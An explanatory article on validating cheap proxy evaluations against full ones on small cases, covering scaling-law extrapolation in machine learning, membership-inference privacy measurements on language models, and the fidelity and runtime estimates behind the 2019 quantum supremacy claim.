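# Testing cheap evaluation proxies on small cases before relying on them at full scale

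## What a proxy evaluation is and how it is checked

A proxy evaluation is a simplified test used in place of a full test that costs too much, takes too long or is impossible to run on the cases that matter most. Engineers, physicists and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) compare the two tests on small cases where they can run both, then rely on the proxy alone for a large case. For example, shipbuilders towed scale models through tanks, and AI developers train a small model to decide how to train a large one.

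The *target evaluation* is the full measurement people want. The *proxy* is a measurement that needs fewer resources and takes its place. The *calibration range* is the set of cases on which people have run both and can compare them. The *target case* is the large, long or advanced case for which they rely on the proxy, and it usually lies outside the calibration range.

The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012), a chapter in a guide to judging computer models, gives the example of someone who wants to know how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres, but has only a 60-metre tower and has never timed a softball. They time a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball from heights up to 60 metres, use the times to estimate two unknown numbers in a formula (the strength of gravity and a coefficient of air friction), and compute the answer. Dropping the softball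 from 100 metres is the target evaluation and the formula is the proxy. The softball's radius and density fall between those of the three tested balls, which gives some reason to trust the prediction, but its surface may differ from theirs, and nobody has dropped anything from above 60 metres. The National Research Council concludes that anyone who calls a model "validated" must also state for which quantity, to what accuracy and under which conditions.

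Engineers call the calibration range the "validation domain". According to *Predictions Outside the Validation Domain*, a note from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, numerical errors are usually modest inside that domain. As the inputs move further outside it, the main uncertainty becomes whether the model's simplifying assumptions still hold.

Much of the recent work on proxies concerns machine learning and uses its terms. A language model learns by predicting text, and its *loss* is its average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text held out from training. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model's *parameters* are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and people usually give a model's size as its number of parameters. *Hyperparameters* are the training settings that the developer chooses,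 such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

### Four ways to make an evaluation cheaper

The most familiar proxy is a smaller system, such as a model with fewer parameters or a training run on less data. Researchers fit scaling laws, the curves that relate a model's loss to its size and training data, to runs of this kind. Another kind of proxy keeps the size but simplifies the structure. Physicists who cannot check the output of a large quantum circuit on an ordinary computer can remove some of its connections and check that version. Evaluators can also shorten the task, testing an AI system on jobs that take a person an hour when they want to know how it would do on jobs that take a month. Or they can collect fewer samples or labels, for instance by scoring a model on part of a benchmark or having a program grade answers that experts would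 otherwise grade.

*Predictable Scaling* (Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta test proposed changes to the models that rank items in a feed. For their larger model, they halved the data and the number of layers, and also cut the number of input features and the size of the model's lookup tables. The savings from these cuts multiply, but each cut may also distort the comparison, and a combination of cuts can make a change that helps at full size appear to hurt.

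### The general procedure

A careful check goes roughly as follows.

1. Run the proxy and the target evaluation on every case where both are affordable.
2. Measure how well they agree, by a standard that suits the decision at hand.
3. Keep at least one larger size out of the fitting. This is the *held-out size*.
4. Predict the result at the held-out size, then measure it.
5. If the prediction was good enough, extrapolate to the target case, with an allowance for error that grows with the distance.

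Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, followed this procedure in particle physics, where earlier work had fitted curves only after all the runs had finished. They trained small neural networks to classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of a collider, and fitted a curve to 136 points, none of which took more than 3 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. Then they trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times that compute. The forecasts of the loss were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most.

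A curve that passes close to all the points is only weak evidence of how well it will extrapolate, but it looks convincing enough that step 3 is the one people are most tempted to skip. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) shows that quite different exponents can fit the same learning curve almost equally well, and that the best-fitting ones are generally not the ones that extrapolate best. Similarly, Uslu and colleagues could set the floor of their curve, meaning the loss that would remain however large the model and its data, anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 with a negligible change in the quality of the fit. This did little harm over the range they tested, but it might much further out.

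If researchers try several fitting methods and keep whichever does best at the held-out size, that size is no longer an independent test. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, therefore used language models with 4 to 34 million parameters for fitting, 67 to 134 million for validation, and 268 million for the final test. This precaution was useful because forcing two exponents in the formula to be equal slightly improved the forecast for the final test but worsened it for the validation group.

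The same experiments show that a poorly tuned proxy can hide a real pattern. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each model size, they saw no relation between size and loss. With 64 combinations they saw a rough curve, and with 256 an accurate one. Small models were more sensitive to their hyperparameters than large ones, so they needed more tuning. A researcher who stopped at 4 combinations might well have concluded that small models are useless as proxies.

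Step 5 allows for error because a small mistake in the slope of a curve matters little near the data but more with every tenfold step away from it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) makes this point with synthetic runs, and recommends repeated runs from different random starting points as well as held-out sizes. Its widening error band is reliable only if the form of the curve is right. If the relation changes at some size (a *change of regime*), the band can be much too narrow.

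### Same value, same order, same winner

A proxy can agree with the target evaluation in at least three senses. The strictest is that both give the same value, within some stated error. A looser one is that both put the candidates in the same order. This is usually measured by a *rank correlation*, a number from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). The third is based on comparing candidates two at a time, and the share of pairs that have the same winner under both evaluations is the *decision accuracy*. If there are no ties, decision accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, so a τ of 0.5 means that the proxy orders three pairs in four the same way as the target.

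The standard a proxy must meet depends on the decision. A developer who must know whether a system's failure rate is below a legal limit, or how much compute will bring the loss down to a given level, needs an accurate value. A proxy that scores every candidate ten points too low is no use for that, but it still ranks the candidates correctly. Someone drawing up a shortlist needs the correct order, mainly near the top. Someone choosing between two designs only needs to know which is better, and a mistake matters little when the two are nearly tied. Decision accuracy does not reflect this, since it counts every wrong choice equally, however much worse the chosen design is.

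A proxy can predict values accurately and still pick the wrong design. The five losses that Uslu and colleagues measured on their larger models range only from 0.758 to 0.786, a spread of about 3.5%. Forecasts accurate to within 1% are good enough for planning a budget, but they would not show which of two designs is better when the two differ by half a percent.

The natural standard for judging a proxy's errors is the noise floor, the variation between repeated full-scale runs of the same model. Wesanekar and colleagues measured the relative gap between each proposed change and the existing model, and expressed the proxy's errors in units of that noise. On the simpler of their two ranking models, the average error was 0.87 units over 14 changes not used in the fitting, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The proxy correctly ordered the six changes whose true effect exceeded the noise. Its ranking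 errors therefore mostly involved near-ties, which a single full-scale run could not have settled with confidence either, though six cases are few. On the larger model, which needs about 35 times the computation for each prediction, the raw proxy did worse, with errors of 2.15 and 1.75 units on two tasks that involve predicting clicks. Fitting learning curves to the proxy runs brought both errors below 0.8 units, but the rank correlations rose only to 0.71, over seven changes.

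### Two curves that cross

A proxy can pass every check on small cases and still give the wrong answer, as in this invented example. Suppose design A has error 2.0 + 1.0/s^0.5 and design B has error 1.8 + 1.4/s^0.25, where s is system size. A team can test sizes only up to 100 and wants to know which design to build at 10,000.

| Size s | Error of A | Error of B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.20 | +0.20 |
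| 10 | 2.32 | 2.59 | +0.27 |
| 100 | 2.10 | 2.24 | +0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2.03 | 2.05 | +0.02 |
| 10,000 | 2.01 | 1.94 | −0.07 |

A has the lower error at all three sizes small enough to test. If the team checks whether the winner at size 1 also wins at sizes 10 and 100, it finds perfect agreement. But B is the better design at 10,000, because its error has a lower floor (1.8 against 2.0), though it takes longer to approach it. The two error curves cross at a size of about 1,470.

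The gap between the designs widened from 0.20 to 0.27 and then fell by about half, to 0.14. That drop was a warning, and a team that recorded only the winner at each size would have missed it. *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how to choose training data with small models, states the general limitation that a ranking at one small size cannot be used to predict that one option will overtake another at some larger size.

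Without noise, the team could have fitted curves and extrapolated them. Three exact readings determine the three unknowns in each formula, and the forecast for B at 10,000 is correct at 1.94. But if the reading of B at size 10 is too low by 0.03, about one percent, the fitted floor for B rises from 1.80 to 1.94, the forecast at 10,000 rises to just above 2.01, and A is again the predicted winner by a small margin. A held-out run at size 1,000 would have exposed the error, because the faulty curve gives 2.09 there and the true value is 2.05. The same run would have shown the two designs almost level, which is reason enough not to commit to A.

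This also happens in real systems. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) compares two ways of training language models, one of which adds a set of changes that helped in small runs. The advantage reversed at roughly 200 to 300 exaflops of training compute (an exaflop here is 10^18 operations). Curves fitted to runs of up to 40 exaflops predicted a reversal between 4,000 and 5,000 exaflops, more than ten times too high. The reversal remained unexplained. In two simpler cases, the cause was a hyperparameter that should have changed with size but did not, so the small runs compared the designs under conditions that did not hold at larger sizes.

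Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put normalisation, a stabilising step, inside a language model. One placement was better at every size they explored. If each placement has its own floor, the fitted curves cross somewhere beyond the tested sizes and the other placement becomes better. If both share a floor, the curves never cross. They could not tell from the data which assumption holds, because estimates of the floor varied widely from sample to sample. They chose the placement that was ahead near the data and easier to tune, which seems sensible but was a judgment rather than a result of the extrapolation.

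### Four kinds of validity

In the example of the crossing curves, the measurements were exact, the comparison was fair and the quantity was the right one, but the small-scale result did not hold at large scale. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) adapt a vocabulary from the social sciences to distinguish such failures. They treat research on large AI models as a search for causal effects. A developer considers a change to a training recipe (the treatment) and wants to know the difference between the average outcome with the change and without it. An estimate of this difference can go wrong in four ways.

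*Statistical validity* is whether an estimate from a limited, noisy sample reflects the true value. *Internal validity* is whether the supposed cause produced the effect. For example, newer models with a new architecture may score higher because of better training data rather than the architecture. *External validity* is whether an effect transfers to other settings. An effect that is real in a small model may be absent or reversed in the large one. *Construct validity* is whether researchers measured the treatment and outcome that the question was about.

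A proxy's main risk depends on what it replaces. With small models, researchers can run many controlled experiments, which keeps noise and confounding manageable, and they can leave the treatment and outcome unchanged. The risk is external validity, because the results may not hold for the full-size model. If researchers instead keep the full-size model and replace the treatment or outcome with one that is easier to run or measure, they avoid the problem of transfer across sizes but may measure something different, as with a score on part of a benchmark.

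König and colleagues insist that experiments on small models alone cannot establish transfer across scale, and that larger experiments are needed. The crossing curves show why. Two relations can agree throughout the calibration range and diverge beyond it, and more precision within the range cannot rule that out. A held-out size helps because it is itself a larger experiment, which extends the tested range. The test by Uslu and colleagues supports forecasts up to about 3 × 10^20 operations for one family of models, but it is weak evidence about runs ten thousand times larger. Beyond the tested range, forecasters have to rely on theory or on a record of similar extrapolations. König and colleagues accept both as support, and note that the record is good for the loss after pretraining (the initial, largest phase of a language model's training) and more mixed for other outcomes.

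Closeness in size is not a reliable substitute either. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) tests nine hyperparameter settings for DPO, a method for training language models on human preferences, at five model sizes. It takes the best setting at each size and applies it at every other size. The resulting loss in performance is measured as regret, which is 0 if the borrowed setting is also the best at the new size and 1 if it is the worst. Regret was 0 when the setting was transferred from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, but 0.997 from 1.7 to 4 billion, a smaller relative step. From 0.6 to 8 billion, it was 0.287.

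### A proxy that measures the wrong thing

The clearest example of a construct failure in König and colleagues concerns privacy. Language models can memorise parts of their training text, and a standard way to measure this leak is a *membership inference attack*, which predicts whether a given document was in a model's training data. Researchers report the result as an AUC, the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen training document a higher score than a randomly chosen outside document. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

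The worry is usually about pretraining, in which a model typically goes through an enormous body of text about once. Repeating pretraining with and without certain documents is very expensive, so researchers often train a finished model further on a small set of documents, typically with several passes, and attack the fine-tuned model. König and colleagues argue that this overstates the leak, because repetition strengthens memory, while a model tends to forget text it saw once, early in a long training run.

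The measured differences are large. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six published attacks on Pythia language models, using text that the models had seen at most once in pretraining. Every AUC was between 0.487 and 0.513 for models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. *SOFT* (2025) reports that some attacks reach an AUC of 0.9 on fully fine-tuned Pythia models. Repetition explains only part of the difference, since *SOFT* finds substantial leakage after a single pass of fine-tuning. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) also points to the much smaller size of fine-tuning datasets.

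In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of repetition by training models from scratch. With the total amount of training text held constant, the attack AUC for a 44-million-parameter model was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. These increases are in the direction König and colleagues describe, at least by this measure. At very low false-alarm rates, which matter most for privacy, the second pass brought no clear increase in attack success.

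The attack in these experiments was also much stronger than the six in Wang and colleagues. It compares the model under attack with 128 others trained on different samples of the data, and it succeeded on models trained on their text only once, with an AUC of up to 0.699. The near-random results of the six weaker attacks therefore probably understate how much pretraining leaks, just as repeated fine-tuning overstates it. Training small models for a single pass is still not enough to predict leakage at full scale, because leakage did not follow a steady trend with size. When Hayes and colleagues trained each model for one pass on an amount of text proportional to its size, the AUC was 0.699 at 85 million parameters, 0.689 at 302 million, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.654 at 604 million.

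## Quantum random circuits too large to verify

In 2019 a team at Google announced that its quantum processor, Sycamore, had taken 200 seconds to finish a task that would take the best classical supercomputer 10,000 years. Checking the output required calculations at least as hard as the task, so the team estimated its quality from simplified versions of the same circuits. Three years later other researchers carried out the full check and confirmed the estimate. The team had also extrapolated to get the figure of 10,000 years, which turned out to be wrong.

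### Random circuit sampling

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and measuring it gives 0 or 1. Before measurement, a group of n qubits has a joint state that assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each of the 2^n possible strings of 0s and 1s. The probability of observing a string is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. A gate is an operation on one or two qubits that changes the amplitudes, and a circuit is a sequence of gates. The processors in this section apply gates in cycles, each with a layer of single-qubit gates followed by a layer of two-qubit gates. The number of cycles is the circuit's depth.

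In random circuit sampling, experimenters draw the gates at random according to fixed rules, run the circuit many times and record one bit string per run. To match the experiment, a classical computer has to produce strings with the same probabilities. The probabilities are uneven because amplitudes reinforce each other for some strings and cancel for others. Nobody knows a quick way to work out which strings are likely. The theorist Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, describes the task as nearly useless in itself. Researchers chose it because it is as easy as possible for a noisy quantum processor while being as hard as possible for a classical one.

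Google's largest circuits had 53 qubits and 20 cycles. Storing all 2^53 (about 9 × 10^15) amplitudes would take about 68 petabytes, according to *Redefining the Quantum Supremacy Baseline With a New Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2021). That is at least ten times the memory of the leading supercomputers of the time.

Real gates make errors. *Fidelity* is the overlap between the state a processor prepares and the state a perfect processor would prepare, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). When errors occur at random, it is roughly the probability that a run has no errors. A classical computer imitating the processor only has to match its fidelity. With the usual methods, imitating samples with a fidelity of 0.2% takes about 0.2% of the computation needed to produce perfect ones. The target evaluation is the processor's fidelity on the largest circuits, because any claim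 that it has beaten classical computers depends on that number.

### The cross-entropy score and the product formula

The Google team measured fidelity through the *linear cross-entropy score*:

score = 2^n × (mean ideal probability of the observed strings) − 1

The experimenters collect strings from the processor, calculate on a classical computer the probability that a perfect processor would produce each one, and average these probabilities. If the output is pure noise, every string is equally likely, so the average is 1/2^n and the score is 0. A perfect processor produces the likely strings more often, which for a deep random circuit raises the average to 2/2^n and the score to 1. The score equals the fidelity F, the fraction of runs free of errors, as long as the failed runs look like noise.

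The statistical error of the score is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of strings. Three million strings give an error of about 0.06 percentage points, so the experiment itself is quick. Computing the exact ideal probability of each string on a classical computer is the difficult part.

A second way to estimate fidelity needs no ideal probabilities at all. Experimenters measure the error rate of each component while the others are also running, and multiply the chances that each one works:

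F ≈ product over all gates of (1 − gate error) × product over all qubits of (1 − preparation and measurement error)

For example, Sycamore's two-qubit gates had an error of about 0.6% and its measurements about 4%. With 430 two-qubit gates and 53 measurements, the formula gives 0.994^430 × 0.96^53, or about 0.9%. The 1,113 single-qubit gates, which fail much less often, reduce this to a few tenths of a percent.

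The product formula assumes that errors are independent. It would fail if errors on neighbouring gates tended to occur together, or if new kinds of error appeared only in large, highly connected states. *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2020) reports that the Google team's measurements differed from the formula by at most 10 to 20%. That is close for a product of about 1,000 gate terms, but the measurements came from simplified circuits.

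### Patch circuits and elided circuits

The simplified circuits have the same number of qubits and cycles as the full ones and nearly the same gates. They are much easier to simulate because the team removed gates along a line that divides the qubits in half.

| Version of the 53-qubit, 20-cycle circuit | All two-qubit gates | Gates across the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 430 | 35 |
| Elided | 408 | 13 |
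| Patch | 395 | 0 |

To make a *patch circuit*, the team removed every gate that crossed the cut. The processor runs both halves at the same time, so stray interference between them still affects the result. A classical computer can simulate each half separately, which takes about 2^27 amplitudes instead of 2^53. The product of the two halves' scores is the estimate for the whole circuit.

The patch circuit has no entanglement between its halves. Entanglement is a quantum correlation that prevents a separate description of each part, and it is the main reason large circuits are hard to simulate. If entanglement between the halves also made the processor less reliable, a patch circuit would not show the effect.

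In an *elided circuit*, the team removed only the crossing gates in the early cycles, which leaves some entanglement between the halves. The classical computer therefore can't just multiply the halves' scores and has to simulate the whole circuit. It follows each half separately and adds up all the ways the remaining crossing gates can link them. Each crossing gate multiplies the number of combinations by up to four, so removing 22 of them saves a factor of up to 4^22, or about 2 × 10^13.

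The Google team compared both versions with full circuits of up to 38 qubits and 14 cycles. Patch scores typically differed from full scores by about 5%, and by 10% at worst. For elided circuits, the average ratio of the simplified score to the full score was 1.01, with a standard deviation of 5%. The team attributed most of this variation to drift in the processor between runs.

The agreement between patch and full circuits is a little less reassuring than it looks. Patch circuits omit some gates and so avoid those gates' errors, which led the team to expect them to score about 10% higher than full circuits. They scored about the same, apparently because the team had tuned its description of the gates for full operation, which lowered the patch circuits' scores. The two effects seem to have cancelled out, but they may not do so at other circuit sizes.

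The target case also differed from the calibration range, with 53 qubits instead of 38 and 20 cycles instead of 14. Most of the test circuits applied their two-qubit gates in a simpler repeating pattern than the target's, which made them easier to simulate. Direct checks of full circuits with the harder pattern and all 53 qubits had reached only 10 cycles.

For the final estimate, the team ran ten elided circuits with 53 qubits and 20 cycles and collected 3 million strings from each. The combined score was 0.224%, with an uncertainty of 0.021 percentage points from sampling error and drift. The team took this score as the fidelity of the full circuits and concluded that it was about six standard deviations above 0.1%.

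*Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2021) used the same method on the Chinese processor Zuchongzhi, comparing the three versions on 10-cycle circuits of 15 to 56 qubits. The average deviation from the full circuits was about 5% for patch circuits and 10% for elided ones. The larger deviation for elided circuits is odd, since they are closer to the full circuits, but the group attributed most of both deviations to fluctuations in the processor. The calibration range already included all 56 qubits, so only the depth had to be extrapolated, from 10 cycles to 20. The estimate for 56 qubits and 20 cycles was 0.066%, with an uncertainty of 0.007 percentage points.

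### The later direct computations

Researchers disagreed about whether an elided circuit is a fair substitute for a full one. Liu, Guo and colleagues pointed out that Google had removed fewer than 30 of more than 1,000 gates, yet by their account this cut the entanglement by more than half. They thought it hard to justify treating the two fidelities as equal. The Google team had argued the opposite for its 53-qubit circuits, reasoning that each of the 13 remaining gates can create at most two units of entanglement, so together they can create up to 26, about the most that two halves of 26 and 27 qubits can share.

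Better classical algorithms made it possible to check the Google team's estimates. Calculations for different strings share many intermediate results, and Kalachev, Panteleev and Yung (2021), in *Multi-Tensor Contraction for XEB Verification of Quantum Circuits*, stored and reused these. They computed the exact scores of Google's full 53-qubit circuits at 12, 14 and 16 cycles on four servers with two graphics processors each. These depths served as held-out sizes because the Google team had published its estimates before anyone knew the exact scores.

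Verifying the 20-cycle circuits required a supercomputer. In *Verifying quantum supremacy experiments with multiple amplitude tensor network contraction*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) computed the exact amplitudes of 3 million strings that Sycamore had produced. The computation used nearly 42 million processor cores of China's new Sunway machine for 8.5 days and cost about 1.5 million yuan.

| Cycles (53 qubits) | Google's estimate | Direct computation | Computed by |
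|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.4% | 1.47% | Kalachev and colleagues |
| 14 | 0.9% | 0.94% | Kalachev and colleagues |
| 16 | 0.6% | 0.60% | Kalachev and colleagues |
| 20 | 0.224 ± 0.021% | 0.191 ± 0.058% | Liu, Chen and colleagues |

The results up to 16 cycles are the stricter test because each is an average over ten circuits. Kalachev and colleagues put the deviation at about 4%, close to what the small-scale comparison had suggested. Liu, Guo and colleagues found lower scores from a million strings at each depth: 1.34% at 12 cycles and 0.73% at 14, each with an uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points. The 14-cycle score is well below the estimate of 0.9%. However, scores for the ten 14-cycle circuits in Kalachev and colleagues' results ranged from 0.71% to 1.26%, so a single low result is not surprising.

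At 20 cycles, the direct score and the estimate differ by about half their combined uncertainty. The direct score is more than three standard deviations above zero, so the signal had not vanished at full depth. But 3 million strings are few for such a faint signal, so the direct score's relative uncertainty is about 30%, and the comparison could miss a true score a quarter below the estimate. Computing all 30 million strings would reduce the uncertainty to about 10%.

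### The estimate of 10,000 years

In the same experiment, the Google team also extrapolated the running time of classical simulations from small circuits to the largest ones. They calculated that imitating the samples at 0.1% fidelity would take 5,000 years on a million processor cores. The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to fidelity, so 0.2% would take about 10,000 years.

The algorithm simulated the two halves of the circuit separately and summed over the combinations of gates crossing the cut between them. The team had good reason to think this was the best algorithm available for these circuits, and had also ordered the two-qubit gates so that it could not take a shortcut across the cut. Circuits chosen to be hard for one algorithm are likely to look harder than they are, unless every other algorithm has the same weakness.

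IBM researchers soon replied that a supercomputer could do the task in several days by storing the amplitudes on disk, as *Statistical Aspects of the Quantum Supremacy Demonstration* (2020) reports. They did not run the calculation. A different approach, *tensor network contraction*, eventually succeeded. It represents the circuit as a network of small tables of numbers and merges them one pair at a time. The order of merging does not affect the answer, but it can change the amount of computation by many orders of magnitude. According to the review *Quantum Advantage* (2026), an improved method of searching for a good order gave an estimated speedup of about 10,000 times over Google's figure, which would reduce 10,000 years to about one year.

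By 2021, Liu, Guo and colleagues needed 276 seconds on the Sunway machine to produce one perfect sample. A million samples at 0.2% fidelity are equivalent to about 2,000 perfect ones, so they estimated that the whole task would take 6.4 days. This is an extrapolation too, but a much safer one, because the full task only repeats the same calculation 2,000 times. Another group actually matched Google's samples about two years after the experiment, and Hangleiter reports that classical computers can now do so within minutes.

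The estimate for Zuchongzhi also fell. Using a tensor network method, Wu and colleagues calculated that the best supercomputer would need 8.2 years for their task. Later that year, researchers estimated that a machine with thousands of graphics processors would need a few days.

Google based both extrapolations on smooth trends in small cases. The fidelity estimate concerned one physical device, and the cause of the trend, an accumulation of nearly independent errors, continued to operate in the larger circuits. The running-time estimate was meant to describe the fastest classical method, but it measured the speed of one method the team had. This was a problem of construct validity, even if the fitted curve was sound, because the time a known algorithm takes is only an upper limit on how long the task must take.

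### When the score stops tracking fidelity

The direct computations confirmed Google's estimate of the score but did not measure the fidelity, which the team wanted to know. Hangleiter calls such estimates a proxy of a proxy, since the scores of simplified circuits stand in for the full circuit's score, which in turn stands in for the fidelity. Comparing patch and elided circuits with full ones tests the first step, from one score to another. It offers little protection if the score is a poor estimate of the fidelity.

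Since 2019, theorists have worked out when that happens. Let ε be the error rate per qubit per cycle, n the number of qubits and d the depth. Fidelity decays roughly as exp(−εnd), because every qubit can fail in every cycle. If ε is below a threshold of about c*/n, where c* is a constant that depends on the layout and gate type, the score decays at the same rate and is a good measure of fidelity. Above the threshold, the score decays only as exp(−κd), where κ is another constant, so more noise still reduces the fidelity but hardly affects the score.

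The reason is that failed runs do not always look like pure noise. An error in one corner of the processor may leave a small group of qubits elsewhere untouched, so their part of the string still resembles the ideal output. Every gate that connects the group to the rest weakens this partial resemblance, but errors in the other qubits do not. Most of the score comes from error-free runs when the processor is good, but on a bad processor these runs are so rare that most of it comes from the partial resemblance.

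A hypothetical example shows why this matters for extrapolation. Suppose c* and κ are both 0.5, each qubit has an error rate of 0.6% per cycle, and the depth is 20. With 50 qubits, εn is 0.3, which is below the threshold, and the score and fidelity are both about 0.25%. With 100 qubits of the same quality, εn is 0.6, which is above the threshold. The fidelity falls to 0.0006%, but the score is about 0.0045%, more than seven times too high. Checking the score against the fidelity at 50 qubits would not have revealed this error, because increasing the number of qubits is enough to change the regime.

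Hangleiter places the 2019 experiment just at the boundary, which nobody knew to look for when the team designed the experiment. The Google team later published a way to locate the boundary and ran larger circuits on better hardware. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) lists circuits of 67 qubits with 32 cycles and 70 qubits with 24 cycles, with estimated scores of 0.1% and 0.2%. These experiments were well below the boundary. To stay below it, developers have to reduce the error rate at least in proportion to the increase in qubits, and Hangleiter finds that the successive experiments did so.

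The product formula gives some protection because it predicts fidelity from the error rates of the parts. A score well above that prediction would be a sign that scores no longer tracked fidelity. But the formula was accurate only to within 10 to 20%, so it might not reveal the small gap expected near the boundary.

### Classical algorithms that raise the score

A competitor can deliberately exploit the gap between score and fidelity with a classical algorithm called a *spoofer*. The simplest kind takes a batch of related strings, such as all those that share most of their digits, and submits the likely ones. This is practical because computing the probabilities of a whole batch takes little more work than computing one. The submitted strings score well even though they come from a tiny fraction of the possible outputs. Kalachev and colleagues mention such an attack on Google's 53-qubit,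 20-cycle circuit. Also checking that the strings are spread out as they should be can detect it.

In a more serious attack, an algorithm deletes the gates across a cut, as in the patch circuit, then simulates the pieces separately and joins their outputs. Deleting the gates acts like very strong noise in a few chosen places, so the fidelity is tiny, but the output still resembles the full circuit's output enough to get a positive score. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of qubits, whereas methods that aim for real fidelity take exponential time.

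How well the attack works depends on the circuit. Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, cite earlier work in which the attack reached 8% of the experimental score on Google's circuits. On the same layout with a two-qubit gate that creates less entanglement, the attack scored 2.4%, about ten times Sycamore's score with its harder gates.

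Hangleiter compares how quickly the scores decay with depth. For circuits like those of Google and the Chinese group, the best spoofers' scores fall by 0.4 to 0.5 per cycle on a logarithmic scale, while the experiments' scores fell by 0.2 to 0.4. The processors are therefore ahead, but not by much, and a better spoofer could overtake them. For this reason, Hangleiter defends the claim that the processors prepared a quantum state with a certain fidelity, rather than treating a high score as the achievement in itself. The experimenters could have measured that fidelity in another way. Accepting the claim requires trust that the device is a quantum processor with ordinary noise. A physicist who built the device will usually grant that, but a customer who receives strings from a remote server may not.

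### Objections to the 2019 estimate

The mathematician Gil Kalai and co-authors have examined the Google experiment in several papers. *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023) separates the claim that the fidelity of the 53-qubit samples was above 0.1% from the claim that a classical supercomputer would need 10,000 years for the same task. They note that the second claim relied mainly on the running time of one algorithm, a concern that proved justified.

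The first claim relied on indirect evidence, namely the product formula and the simplified circuits. *Statistical Aspects of the Quantum Supremacy Demonstration* noted in 2020 that nobody could test the archived 53-qubit samples directly. Kalai and co-authors also observe that a patch circuit's score is calculated by multiplying two separate results, unlike a full circuit's score. At Kalai's suggestion, Kalachev and colleagues computed exact scores for more of Google's circuits, with 14 cycles and fewer than 53 qubits. The average scores were close to the product formula's predictions.

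Hangleiter's general answer to sceptics is that different extrapolations to the largest circuits agree. Estimates from smaller circuits, from simplified circuits of the same size, and from the error rates of single components all gave consistent values. Hangleiter compares them to several lines that cross at the same point, which would be a strange coincidence if the value there were wrong.

This is a good argument, although its lines of evidence are not entirely independent. Patch and elided circuits both come from removing gates across a cut, and the Google team measured the component error rates on the same processor with a small-scale version of the same score. Both the patch circuits and the product formula could have missed a fault that appeared only in large, fully entangled states. The elided circuits made that less likely. The direct computation at 20 cycles is better evidence than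 any of these checks because it needs no assumption about simplified circuits.

When Hangleiter informally asked researchers in the field whether anyone had achieved a quantum advantage, fewer than half said yes. The most common reason for doubt seemed to be that classical computers had simulated the 2019 experiment soon afterwards. Many of those asked did not know about the larger, later experiments, which no one has simulated as far as Hangleiter knows. The failed estimate of running time therefore seems to have hurt the claim more than any doubt about the fidelity.

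### Running the circuit backwards

Another test of fidelity avoids classical simulation. The processor starts from a known string, applies a random circuit, and then applies the inverse of each gate in reverse order. A perfect processor would always return to the starting string, so the share of runs in which a real one does so estimates the fidelity of the whole sequence. Physicists call this a *mirror benchmark* or, by an older name, a Loschmidt echo.

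The Google team used this test on its 70-qubit circuits, and the result agreed with its other estimates. Quantinuum relied on it for a 56-qubit trapped-ion processor, which has lower error rates and can connect any pair of qubits. *The computational power of random quantum circuits in arbitrary geometries* (2024) compared the return probability with the cross-entropy score on circuits for which both could be computed, varying the number of qubits at a depth of 12 and the depth at 40 qubits. The two measures agreed, so Quantinuum's researchers then used the reversal test alone for circuits too large to score.

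The test can overestimate fidelity because some errors may cancel. A gate that always turns a qubit slightly too far may turn it back by the same amount in the reverse half. The test also never puts the processor in the state that it would reach by running forwards for the full depth, because the second half of the sequence undoes the first.

Sedrakyan and colleagues, at the company BlueQubit, combined a reversal test with patch circuits on a 120-qubit IBM processor that customers can use through the cloud. Their circuits had 61 qubits and 36 cycles. For the patch test, they divided the qubits into three or four patches of at most 21 qubits, each of which an ordinary computer can simulate exactly. The test cannot detect errors on the couplers (the links between neighbouring qubits) that the division removes. Three patches remove 12 to 14 of the 102 couplers, and four patches remove 19 to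 23. They therefore used five different divisions for each number of patches, so that the result did not depend on one particular set of missing couplers.

The reversal test covers this gap. Its circuit leaves out the boundary gates of one division in the first cycle, those of another in the second, and so on. This keeps the number of gates within about 2% of the three-patch circuits, but every coupler is used at some point and the qubits remain connected. To stop errors from cancelling, the researchers ran each circuit in 64 versions with different random adjustments, which leave the ideal result unchanged but turn systematic errors into random ones. They also started from random strings with about as many 1s as 0s. The processor misread 1s as 0s about 1.3% of the time but 0s as 1s only 0.2% of the time, so a test that always started and ended with zeros would have given too favourable a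 result.

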